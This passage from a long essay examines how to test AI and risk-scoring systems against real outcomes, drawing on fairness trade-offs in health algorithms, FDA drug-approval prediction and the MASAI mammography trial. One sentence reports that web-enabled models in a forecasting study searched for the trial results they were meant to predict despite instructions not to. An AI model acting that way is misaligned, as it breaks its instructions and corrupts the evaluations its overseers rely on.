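Suppose the designer tries to equalise the errors by moving 300 randomly chosen people in group A from the 60% rating to the 10% rating. Sensitivity in group A falls to 60%, the same as in group B. But the 10% rating now covers 500 people in group A, of whom 200 (40%) have the outcome, so it badly understates their risk. The false-alarm rate in group A falls only to 40%, still four times the rate in group B.

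The reason is arithmetical. Let p be the share of a group with the outcome, s the sensitivity, and v the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Out of N people, the system correctly flags pNs. For each correct flag it makes (1 − v) / v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

The false-alarm rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.96 = 0.64 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 0.10 for group B. If two groups have the same v and the same s but different base rates p, their false-alarm rates must differ, except in trivial or unlikely cases such as a system that makes no errors. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) independently established this conflict for somewhat different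 versions of the criteria.

Which criterion should come first depends on the decision. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) put calibration first for care programmes, where giving a place to one patient takes it from another. They give more weight to sensitivity in emergency triage, where a missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm. At one medical centre, they found that the Emergency Severity Index caught critical conditions better in White patients than in Black patients.

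### Why both criteria miss a wrong outcome

Both definitions compare a system's scores with the recorded outcome. If that is the wrong outcome, a system can satisfy both and still be unfair. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are seriously ill. All 200 in group A get treatment and run up high costs. In group B only 100 do, because the other 100 can't get to a hospital. A system that predicts high costs perfectly flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. Measured against costs, it is calibrated and has 100% sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so the two criteria no longer conflict. But it has found every seriously ill person in group A and only half of those in group B.

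Someone has to decide what outcome the system should predict, and then check its predictions against that outcome. Better prediction of the current target would not help, since the system already predicts it perfectly. Nor would removing race from the data, because the commercial algorithm's data never included it.

### Trying several outcomes

The playbook turns this into a procedure. The organisation first writes down the decision that the score will affect and what an ideal system would predict. It then lists the recorded quantities closest to that ideal, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and emergency visits. For each one, it compares the averages of patient groups with the same existing score. If one group is consistently sicker, its members have to be in greater need to get the same help. Finally, the organisation retrains the system on the most promising outcomes and checks who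 would gain or lose a place.

The 2019 study did this for three outcomes. The table shows the share of all patients' costs and illness that the top 3% accounted for under each version of the algorithm.

| Trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
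| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Suppose the programme has 1,000 places. Training the system to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs would give 126 more places to Black patients and 126 fewer to White patients. The selected group would have about 40% more chronic illness in total and account for about a quarter less of total spending. Its avoidable costs would be almost the same, so an insurer hoping to prevent emergencies would lose almost nothing by switching. A version trained on avoidable costs would suit that insurer even better, though it would select fewer Black patients than the version trained on illness. Hospitals can use the table to compare these trade-offs before buying a system, though it doesn't settle which of the two versions they should prefer.

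A hospital could test a sepsis model in the same way, by scoring it against billing codes, the formal sepsis criteria, a clinician's first order that suggests they suspect sepsis, and death. The first version of Epic's model would have looked good against billing codes but useless against the clinician's first order.

The procedure fails if every candidate measure has the same fault. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded chronic conditions, no blood pressure reading and no bill, so all three measures will understate the needs of a group with poor access to care. Likewise, every definition of sepsis that requires a culture order leaves out patients whose infection nobody suspected. To find them, a hospital could ask specialists to read the full records of a random sample of patients, including some whom doctors never treated for infection. The specialists will sometimes disagree,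 and they can judge only what someone wrote down, but their errors will differ from those in the billing data.

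## Drug approval: testing AI on a regulator's past decisions

Drug regulation leaves a much clearer record than sepsis care does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, and each decision has a date, a yes or no, and written reasons. This should make a retrospective test easier, but newspapers and investors follow the decisions closely, so a language model's training data probably includes many of the answers. The FDA also kept most of its rejection letters secret until 2025.

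### How the FDA decides

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 gives a first idea of whether the drug works and at what dose, and phase 3 tests it on a larger group, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then sends the FDA the trial data, a description of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label.

A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists reviews the application, and inspectors may visit the factory. For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public, but the vote isn't binding. In November 2020 a committee considered Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. None of the 11 members voted to accept the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.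 The FDA approved Aduhelm seven months later because the drug reduced a protein in the brain. An AI system that recommended rejecting Aduhelm would be counted as correct if it were tested against the committee's vote, but not if it were tested against the FDA's decision.

If the FDA can't approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the problems and what the company must do about them. Most letters concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. The company can fix the problems and apply again. An AI system that has read only the trial results may judge a drug correctly and still disagree with the FDA if the agency objected to something at the factory.

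### What Elsa does, and who has tested it

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. According to AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code, and the agency was already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and to pick targets for inspection. The FDA said that Elsa ran in a secure government cloud and that its models were not trained on companies' data. In December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, in reviews and inspections (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026).

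Elsa is officially meant to support reviewers, who still make the judgements. But the European Research Council's objection to reviewers relying on AI summaries also applies to Elsa.

The FDA does not appear to have published Elsa's error rate or any test of it on past applications. According to RAPS, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, said that staff had tried AI tools before the launch and found that some could speed up reviews. That finding does not show whether the tools' summaries were accurate.

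The FDA has helped to test how well models read drug labels. In a March 2026 talk listed as FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels*, Russ Altman of Stanford University presented an accuracy benchmark built with the FDA's Office of Generic Drugs. *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark for generic drug assessment, compares a model's answers with reference answers taken from the labels. GPT-5.1 marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the developers stress that these marks are only a proxy for the truth. Every label in the test belongs to a drug that the FDA has already approved, so a model could get full marks and still be poor at deciding whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

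Staff have given mixed accounts of Elsa. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* reported in June 2025 that some staff said it was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. In July, CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa useful for work such as meeting notes (Gizmodo, *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). Three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Walsh acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models (The Decoder, *FDA is using an AI system*).

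Six people can show that the errors happened but not how often. They were also describing an early version of Elsa, which the FDA has since updated. The agency could easily measure the rate of invented references without using past decisions. If it looked up 500 references from Elsa's summaries and 15 did not exist, the rate would be 3%. Checking whether Elsa had misrepresented real studies would take longer, because someone would have to read them.

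It is unclear who would order such a test. Martin Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, resigned in May 2026 after reports that the White House planned to fire him, according to the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2026). Walsh and the acting chief information officer also left. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority, but a former FDA official quoted by Bilodeau did not know who was in charge of it. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, and by 1 December Sara Brenner was acting commissioner for the second time, as Gardner reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

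When the FDA proposed a pilot of AI in early-phase trials, companies and academics asked it to set specific goals and metrics for success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

### How well would "always approve" do?

Drug companies already use AI to study past FDA decisions, hoping to find weak points in their own applications before submitting them, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Judging how well AI predicts FDA decisions requires knowing how often the agency approves applications.

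The best-known count of FDA decisions on new drugs comes from a 2014 article in the journal JAMA, which the software firm IntuitionLabs (2026) uses to classify rejection letters. The article covered 302 applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them on the first attempt and another 71 after the company applied again. Researchers' choice of drugs can also produce a very different approval rate. Bioanalysis Zone's *Machine learning to predict drug approval likelihood prior to clinical trials* describes a model for drugs that have not yet entered human trials, developed on 1,404 approved and 1,070 unapproved drugs.

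| Question | Approved | Accuracy of "always approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the FDA approve the drug on the first attempt? | 151 of 302 | 50% |
| Will it approve the drug eventually? | 222 of 302 | 74% |
| Will it approve a drug that it has already turned down once? | 71 of 151 | 47% |
| Is this drug one of the approved ones in the sample of 2,474? | 1,404 of 2,474 | 57% |

A model with 70% accuracy would therefore be useful for predicting the outcome of first attempts but not eventual approval. The last row also doesn't reflect drug development as a whole, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

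Statistical models predict drug approvals clearly better than chance. *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2017) used data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs, with more than 140 facts about each, and filled gaps with statistical estimates instead of discarding incomplete cases. The AUC was 0.78 for predicting approval from phase 2 and 0.81 from phase 3 (also reported in Siah, 2017). A rule that approves everything would score 0.5. The drug company Novartis and MIT later held a contest to improve on this work. The two winning teams reached 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the MIT model (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting drug approvals*).

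These figures don't measure agreement with the FDA's reviewers. Many drugs fail because the company never applies for approval after a disappointing trial, so the FDA makes no decision. A model can get a high AUC largely by predicting which projects companies will abandon.

Newer systems work with text. *Language Interaction Network for Clinical Trial Approval Estimation* (2024) combines a trial's description with disease codes, and its scores roughly matched actual approval rates. *DrugReasoner*, by Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Motahharynia and colleagues (2026), adapts a LLaMA language model to compare a molecule with similar approved and unapproved ones and explain its prediction. *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval* comes closest to a test of judgement. Its researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, two small models from 2025, the papers from 208 phase 3 cancer trials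 and asked them to determine from the text alone whether the FDA had approved the drug.

### The answer in the training data

All 208 trials began between 1990 and January 2021, so the FDA had probably decided on most of the drugs before OpenAI trained the models. A model can learn a decision from the FDA's announcement, a news report, or any later paper that mentions doctors prescribing the drug. Telling the model to use only the text does not remove what it learned in training, and a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or recalled it.

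Suppose we test a model on 100 old applications, of which the FDA approved 74. The model has memorized the decisions in 60 cases and gets them all right. It judges the other 40 without a memorized answer and gets 30 right (75%), for a total score of 90%. On new applications, where it has no memorized answers, the same model would score 75%, about the same as approving every application.

The usual remedy is to test the model on cases decided after its training data ends. *CT Open* (2026) does this for clinical trial results, which are closely related to approval. Its developers deliberately tested Claude Opus 4.5, whose knowledge ran to the end of August 2025, on an older set of trials whose results it might have seen and a newer set whose results it could not have seen. On the newer set, it did worse than two older models, GPT-5 and o3-mini, on four measures. The developers contrast this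 with its results on the older set, where they suspect memory may have helped. The two sets contained different trials, so the contrast is only weak evidence of this. *DeepImagine* (2026), which uses the newer set, warns that most earlier collections include trials whose results are probably in models' training data.

The main drawback for drug approval is that new cases are scarce. The FDA approved 355 new drugs from 2009 to 2018, or about 36 a year. If it eventually approves 74% of applications, it decides about 48 a year. A model that was right about 38 of those (79%) could have a true accuracy anywhere from 66% to 88%, so nobody could tell whether it was better than always predicting approval, which would be right 74% of the time. As with tests against citations, the model would probably be out of use by the time there were enough cases.

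Models that can search the web must also be kept from finding the results they are asked to predict. *AUTOCT* (2025), a system that predicts trial results, lets its language model retrieve only documents published before the trial began. This filter does not remove what the model learned in training, but it is clearly necessary. In the CT Open study, both models with web search used much of their search allowance to look for the trial results, despite instructions not to.

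Researchers can also hide the names of the drug and the company. This works best for common kinds of drug. In a rare disease with only two or three drugs ever tested, the disease and the size of the trial identify the drug, and if the researchers hide those too, the model can't judge the evidence. Researchers can check only roughly whether a model recognises its material. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) asked a model where to submit papers that the journal *Science* had already published. The model never suggested *Science* unprompted, and chose it 12% of the time from a list of four journals. That is reassuring, but a model might remember what a paper found without connecting it to its journal.

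### Forecasts made before the decision

Leakage is least likely when the AI forecasts a decision that has not yet been made. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) gives an example of a forecast made on 24 September 2026, two days before the FDA's deadline for zilurgisertib. The drug is for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a rare disease in which muscle and other soft tissue turns to bone. The system ran four separate searches, which produced estimates of the chance of approval from 53% to 60%. In one search, it questioned whether Sohonos, an earlier drug for the disease, was a relevant precedent. In another, it checked and found that the FDA had approved Sohonos using the same measure of new bone and a weaker study. The system gave more weight to this checked finding.

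One forecast proves very little, because a 60% forecast is compatible with either decision. A fair test needs dozens of forecasts, with the model and scoring rule fixed in advance, so testers have to wait for enough new cases. Forecasters may also publish only their successes unless they have to register every forecast publicly.

Answers can leak to a model even when studies are registered in advance. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models without web access on such studies, but could not rule out that some researchers had changed their registered plans after seeing results, which would give the models a hint. A drug company can similarly change a trial's main goal while the trial is running.

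Predicting the FDA's decision well is also different from judging the drug well. The forecasting system had to predict what the FDA would announce by Friday night, although the deadline was on Saturday, so it relied partly on the agency's habit of dating approvals on weekdays. That habit is sensible evidence for the forecast an investor wants, but it has nothing to do with whether the drug helps patients. A reviewer needs an independent opinion on that question.

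### The missing rejection letters

The FDA normally publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. For decades it treated its letters refusing approval as confidential, and companies decided what to reveal about them. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases reflected only 93 of them (14%), according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

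An AI system trained on press releases would learn a very incomplete account of why drugs fail. Testing a system against them would be just as misleading, because a perfect system that named all 687 reasons would match the press releases on 93, and the other 594 would look like false alarms.

The FDA began publishing complete response letters in bulk in July 2025, with about 200 for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89, mostly for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters promptly. Lawyers objected that this broke with the agency's own position on confidentiality (Arnold & Porter, *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition*, 2025; Dickos and Butler, *CRL Release Update*, 2026). The FDA paused the releases in April 2026, after an unnamed company filed a petition against them, and published another 14 letters on 10 July, according to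 Fierce Biotech (2026). By August its database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs. On 12 November, Liu reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

The first two batches of published letters overrepresent drugs that later won approval. About 200 of the 289 letters (69%) were for such drugs, whereas only 47% of the 151 applications that failed at first between 2000 and 2012 were later approved. Someone who trained a model on these batches would conclude that most rejected drugs are eventually approved, mainly because the FDA chose to publish the letters for approved drugs first.

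The FDA has every letter and every application, so it could run a much better test than any outsider. It could give an AI system old applications as the companies first submitted them, on its own secure computers, and ask for a list of problems. Specialists would then compare the list with the FDA's letter. The letters in the 2015 analysis gave about 11 reasons each, so this comparison would give far more detail than a yes-or-no verdict. If the system found 8 of 11 reasons and added 5 others, the specialists would have to check those 5 against the application, as the 45 scientists did with AI reviews of papers, because some could be real faults that the FDA's reviewers had missed. Using unpublished letters would also reduce leakage, since the model could not have been trained on them.

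### What happens after approval

The FDA's decisions are sometimes wrong, and later outcomes can reveal this. The clearest evidence comes from accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour, while it runs another trial to confirm that patients do better. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

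Safety warnings are harder to interpret. In November 2026 the FDA warned of a rare eye condition in people who use GLP-1 products, the group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic, according to RAPS's *This Week*. A drug with a warning may still do far more good than harm, so the warning does not mean that the approval was a mistake. Reviewers also could not always have foreseen the danger. If a side effect affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Popular drugs also receive more warnings because more people take them.

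All these outcomes exist only for drugs the FDA approved so, as with the heart tests, the record can show the effect of extra refusals but not of extra approvals. Suppose an AI system would have refused 20 of 74 approved drugs, including 3 of the 4 that turned out to be useless or harmful. A regulator can weigh the 3 mistakes prevented against the 17 good drugs kept from patients. If the system would also have approved 10 drugs the FDA refused, nobody can tell how many would have helped.

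Other countries' decisions fill a little of this gap by providing outcomes for some drugs that the FDA never approved. PTC Therapeutics tried for 12 years to get its muscular dystrophy drug Translarna approved in the United States before withdrawing its application, according to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?*. The EU had authorised the drug conditionally in 2014 and declined to renew the authorisation in 2025 because further studies had not confirmed that it worked. But regulators tend to disagree on borderline cases, so we can learn little from these drugs about the rest.

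### Should an AI system follow precedent?

An AI system that disagrees with an old decision may be applying a newer standard. The FDA now has a set of evidence principles for rare diseases, for example, and the forecasting system counted them in zilurgisertib's favour. An application that failed in 2010 might succeed today with the same data. An old approval should also now be a refusal if scientists have since learned that a laboratory measure the FDA once trusted does not predict how patients will do.

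Agreement with past decisions is still desirable in an AI system, because companies design trials years before they apply and need a predictable standard of evidence to do so sensibly. Patients can also fairly complain if the FDA demands more proof for their drug than for a similar one. Citeline contrasts leucovorin, for which the FDA accepted the size of the effect as evidence, with idebenone, for which it wants a new trial. A system that retrieved the most similar past cases would at least make reviewers explain such differences. It might also help people notice outside pressure, which is difficult at present, according to RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*.

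One objection to testing AI on past decisions is that precedent preserves old mistakes. If the FDA was wrong to approve Aduhelm on the basis of its effect on a protein, a system that treats the approval as a model will recommend more drugs on equally weak grounds. Precedents can also conflict. The FDA refused bitopertin because its maker, Disc Medicine, had not shown that the laboratory measure in its trial was associated with a benefit to patients. The two cases involve different diseases and measures, so both decisions could be right, but a system can't learn that from the decisions alone. FDA policy also changes with the agency's leadership. In July 2026 the acting commissioner reversed some of his predecessor's policies, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, so even decisions from the same year may follow different rules.

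The secrecy of past rejections also biases the precedents that an AI system can find. Suppose the FDA has received 20 applications that each relied on one small study without a comparison group, and it approved 5 and rejected 15. If only the approvals are public, the system will find 5 precedents, all favouring the drug. The Sohonos precedent has this weakness because the forecasting system could find an approval based on a weak study but could not find rejections that the FDA had never published.

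I think consistency matters more for procedure than for verdicts. A company should be able to rely on the FDA to ask for the same kind of evidence as it did last year, unless the agency has announced a change, but the company has no similar right to expect the agency to repeat a mistake.

A retrospective test can separate the two if specialists judge each disputed case twice, once by the standards of the year the FDA decided and once by today's, without knowing which verdict was the FDA's. For example, if an AI system disagrees with the FDA on 30 of 100 old applications, specialists would judge those 30 by both sets of standards.

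| Specialists' view of the AI system's verdict | Disputed cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong by both standards | 12 |
| Right by the old standard | 8 |
| Right only by today's standard | 10 |

Agreement with the record would be 70%, which counts all 30 disputed cases as errors. By today's standard, the system made at most 20 errors in those cases, and in 8 it may have caught a decision that was wrong under the FDA's own rules at the time. The specialists would need unusual discipline to set hindsight aside, because they too will remember how the famous drugs turned out.

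## Breast screening: from old mammograms to a randomised trial

When the FDA refuses a drug, nobody finds out how it would have affected patients. Breast screening has a milder version of this problem, because a cancer that radiologists miss will often cause symptoms within a year or two, and the diagnosis will enter the woman's medical record. Researchers in Sweden used these later diagnoses to test AI, first on stored mammograms (breast X-rays) and then in a trial of about 106,000 women.

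### Two readers and the cancers they miss

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first one's decision. If either reader finds the images suspicious, two radiologists discuss them and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

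An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Because they appear among women whom the readers did not recall, counting them greatly reduces the selective labels problem. However, a slow-growing tumour that both readers missed can go undiagnosed for more than two years, and the woman will be recorded as healthy.

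### Testing AI on stored mammograms

Early tests gave mixed results. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* cites a 2021 BMJ review that found 34 of 36 AI systems less accurate than a single radiologist. In other retrospective tests, AI did as well as radiologists or better.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, looked at cancers that double reading had missed. They collected the earlier screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers and ran them through Transpara 1.5.0, a commercial image-analysis program. It scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all screening examinations at each score.

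The program gave the top score to 143 of the 429 earlier mammograms. Two radiologists, who knew that every woman had later developed cancer, saw at least faint signs of it in 96 of those 143, and the program had marked the right place in 83 of the 96. Lång and colleagues concluded that AI could potentially prevent up to 19.3% of interval cancers (83 of 429). No reader could have detected most of the others, because the two radiologists found no sign of cancer in 61% of the earlier mammograms.

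Every woman in the sample had cancer, so false alarms could not be counted. In an ordinary screening population, about 44 in 1,000 examinations with the top score show cancer. A programme that recalled everyone with that score would recall about 1,000 of every 10,000 women, 956 of them without cancer, whereas Swedish programmes recall about 300. At a threshold that would recall only 1% of women, the potential reduction in interval cancers fell to 4.7%.

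Stored images also could not show what radiologists would do with the score. They might dismiss a correct mark, recall more healthy women because a high score worried them, or look less carefully at an image with a low score. Lång and colleagues called their figure a theoretical estimate and wanted a prospective study to settle these questions.

### What a silent trial adds

A silent trial, like la Caixa's in 2022, runs the system on new cases but hides its output from the people making decisions. The outcomes don't exist yet, so they can't leak into the test. The trial also tests the system on the hospital's current equipment and patients.

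These conditions can make a large difference. *The silent trial* describes a model that used images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The team found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was blocked, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent trials.

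*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them. Melissa McCradden leads a project to write guidelines and wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. But a silent trial can't show how radiologists respond to a score, because they never see it. The trial also creates an ethical problem if the hidden output includes a strong warning about a woman the radiologists have just cleared.

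### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. It used a later version of the same program, Transpara 1.7.0. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, the procedure was as follows:

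1. The program gave the examination a risk score, which the radiologists could see.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first.
4. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

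Radiologists made every decision to recall. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The investigators deliberately showed them the AI scores, hoping that automation bias would help. Readers might order fewer needless recalls after seeing a low score and be more alert after seeing a high one. Because single reading might miss cancers, the investigators planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000.

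Lång and colleagues published that check in 2023. The detection rate for the full trial followed in 2025, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers.

| Result | Published | With AI | Double reading without AI |
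|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, first 80,020 women | 2023 | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled, first 80,020 | 2023 | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) |
| Readings, first 80,020 | 2023 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all 105,915 women | 2025 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, all women | 2026 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, all women | 2026 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity, all women | 2026 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

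Among the first 80,020 women, the AI group had 41 more cancers detected, only 44 more recalls and 44% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be about 740 hours. The difference in detection could still have been due to chance at that stage. It was clearer in the full trial, where the AI group had 29% more cancers detected (margin of error 9% to 51%).

The interval cancer result needs careful reading because MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The investigators chose a margin of 20%, so at the control group's rate they were willing to accept up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for roughly 92,000 fewer readings. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement, as is how much weight to give a missed emergency in triage.

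The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI procedure passed.

The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although many reports describe this result as a 12% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If 175 cancers fell at random into two equal groups, a gap of 11 or more would occur over 40% of the time. The gap was larger for aggressive types, 43 against 59, but chance would produce one at least that large about one time in seven. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was "not powered to show superiority" (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The true effect could also be as large as the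 19% reduction that the 2021 study suggested was possible.

### Would the extra cancers have done harm?

Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery or other treatment. Of the 41 extra cancers in the 2023 report, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lång and colleagues recognised that this could be a sign of overdiagnosis, since some in situ cancers never progress.

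The higher sensitivity does not settle the matter. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. On these figures, around 65 of the extra cancers would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. The trial can't show how many would have been found later and how many never would have been.

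The investigators' main reply is that most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also takes this as a sign of real benefit. The finding is encouraging because invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous, but a harmless invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

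Later screening rounds should provide better evidence. Lång and colleagues point out that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it. If AI is mostly finding dangerous cancers earlier, later rounds should find fewer advanced ones. MASAI covered only one round, and Sánchez notes that its endpoints did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

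### One centre and one version of the software

All the MASAI mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read them. Most were experienced, and a less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more. The radiologist Amy Patel points out in Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that American hospitals normally use one reader, so they have no second reading to save. Lång and colleagues accept these limits, but expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists.

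Results from elsewhere are mostly favourable, although the studies tested different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which single readers with AI support found 13.8% more cancers, and a Swedish study in which replacing one of two readers with AI did not reduce detection. It advises against using the pooled average of these studies and MASAI. Pickover's *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (2026) reports that a British test of a different product, MIA, suggested that AI could raise detection by 10.4%. The National Health Service has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

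Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested a different use of AI. The program identified women at high risk despite a normal mammogram, and the trial assessed whether an extra MRI scan benefited them. Women who had the scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth of that among women who did not, according to *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026). This is close to the experiment that the heart-attack researchers wanted. The trial does not show that the AI chose women better than a simpler rule would, such as one based on breast density.

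In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without. The investigators acknowledge as a limitation that they did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Without those data, which would be hard to collect afterwards, nobody can check whether the AI procedure worked equally well for all ethnic groups.

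Software updates raise a further problem, because the version in the trial was nearly five years old by the time the final results appeared in January 2026. The investigators plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. They also want hospitals to monitor the software in use. Re-running the images is a sensible way to catch a version that has become worse, but it is another retrospective test, so it can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. The control group's images will be more useful for these tests, because AI didn't influence who was recalled in that group.

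### Could other fields run such a trial?

MASAI assigned women to the two groups at random, so the investigators could compare the groups' totals without establishing what would have happened to any particular woman under the other procedure. A research funder could do the same by splitting its applications at random, giving half to an ordinary panel and half to a panel with AI help, and funding the same share of each. It could then compare the two sets of funded projects without knowing how the rejected ones would have turned out.

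The Swedish investigators could match participants with a regional cancer registry. Drug regulators have comparable records of deaths, side effects and withdrawals, at least for drugs on the market. Conferences and funders can trace publications and citations, but these records are patchier, especially for rejected work.

Each woman's outcome was also known fairly soon, after about two years. Citations, the results of grants and some drug failures, such as Makena's, take much longer to appear, so an AI system tested against them in a trial would probably be obsolete before the trial ended.

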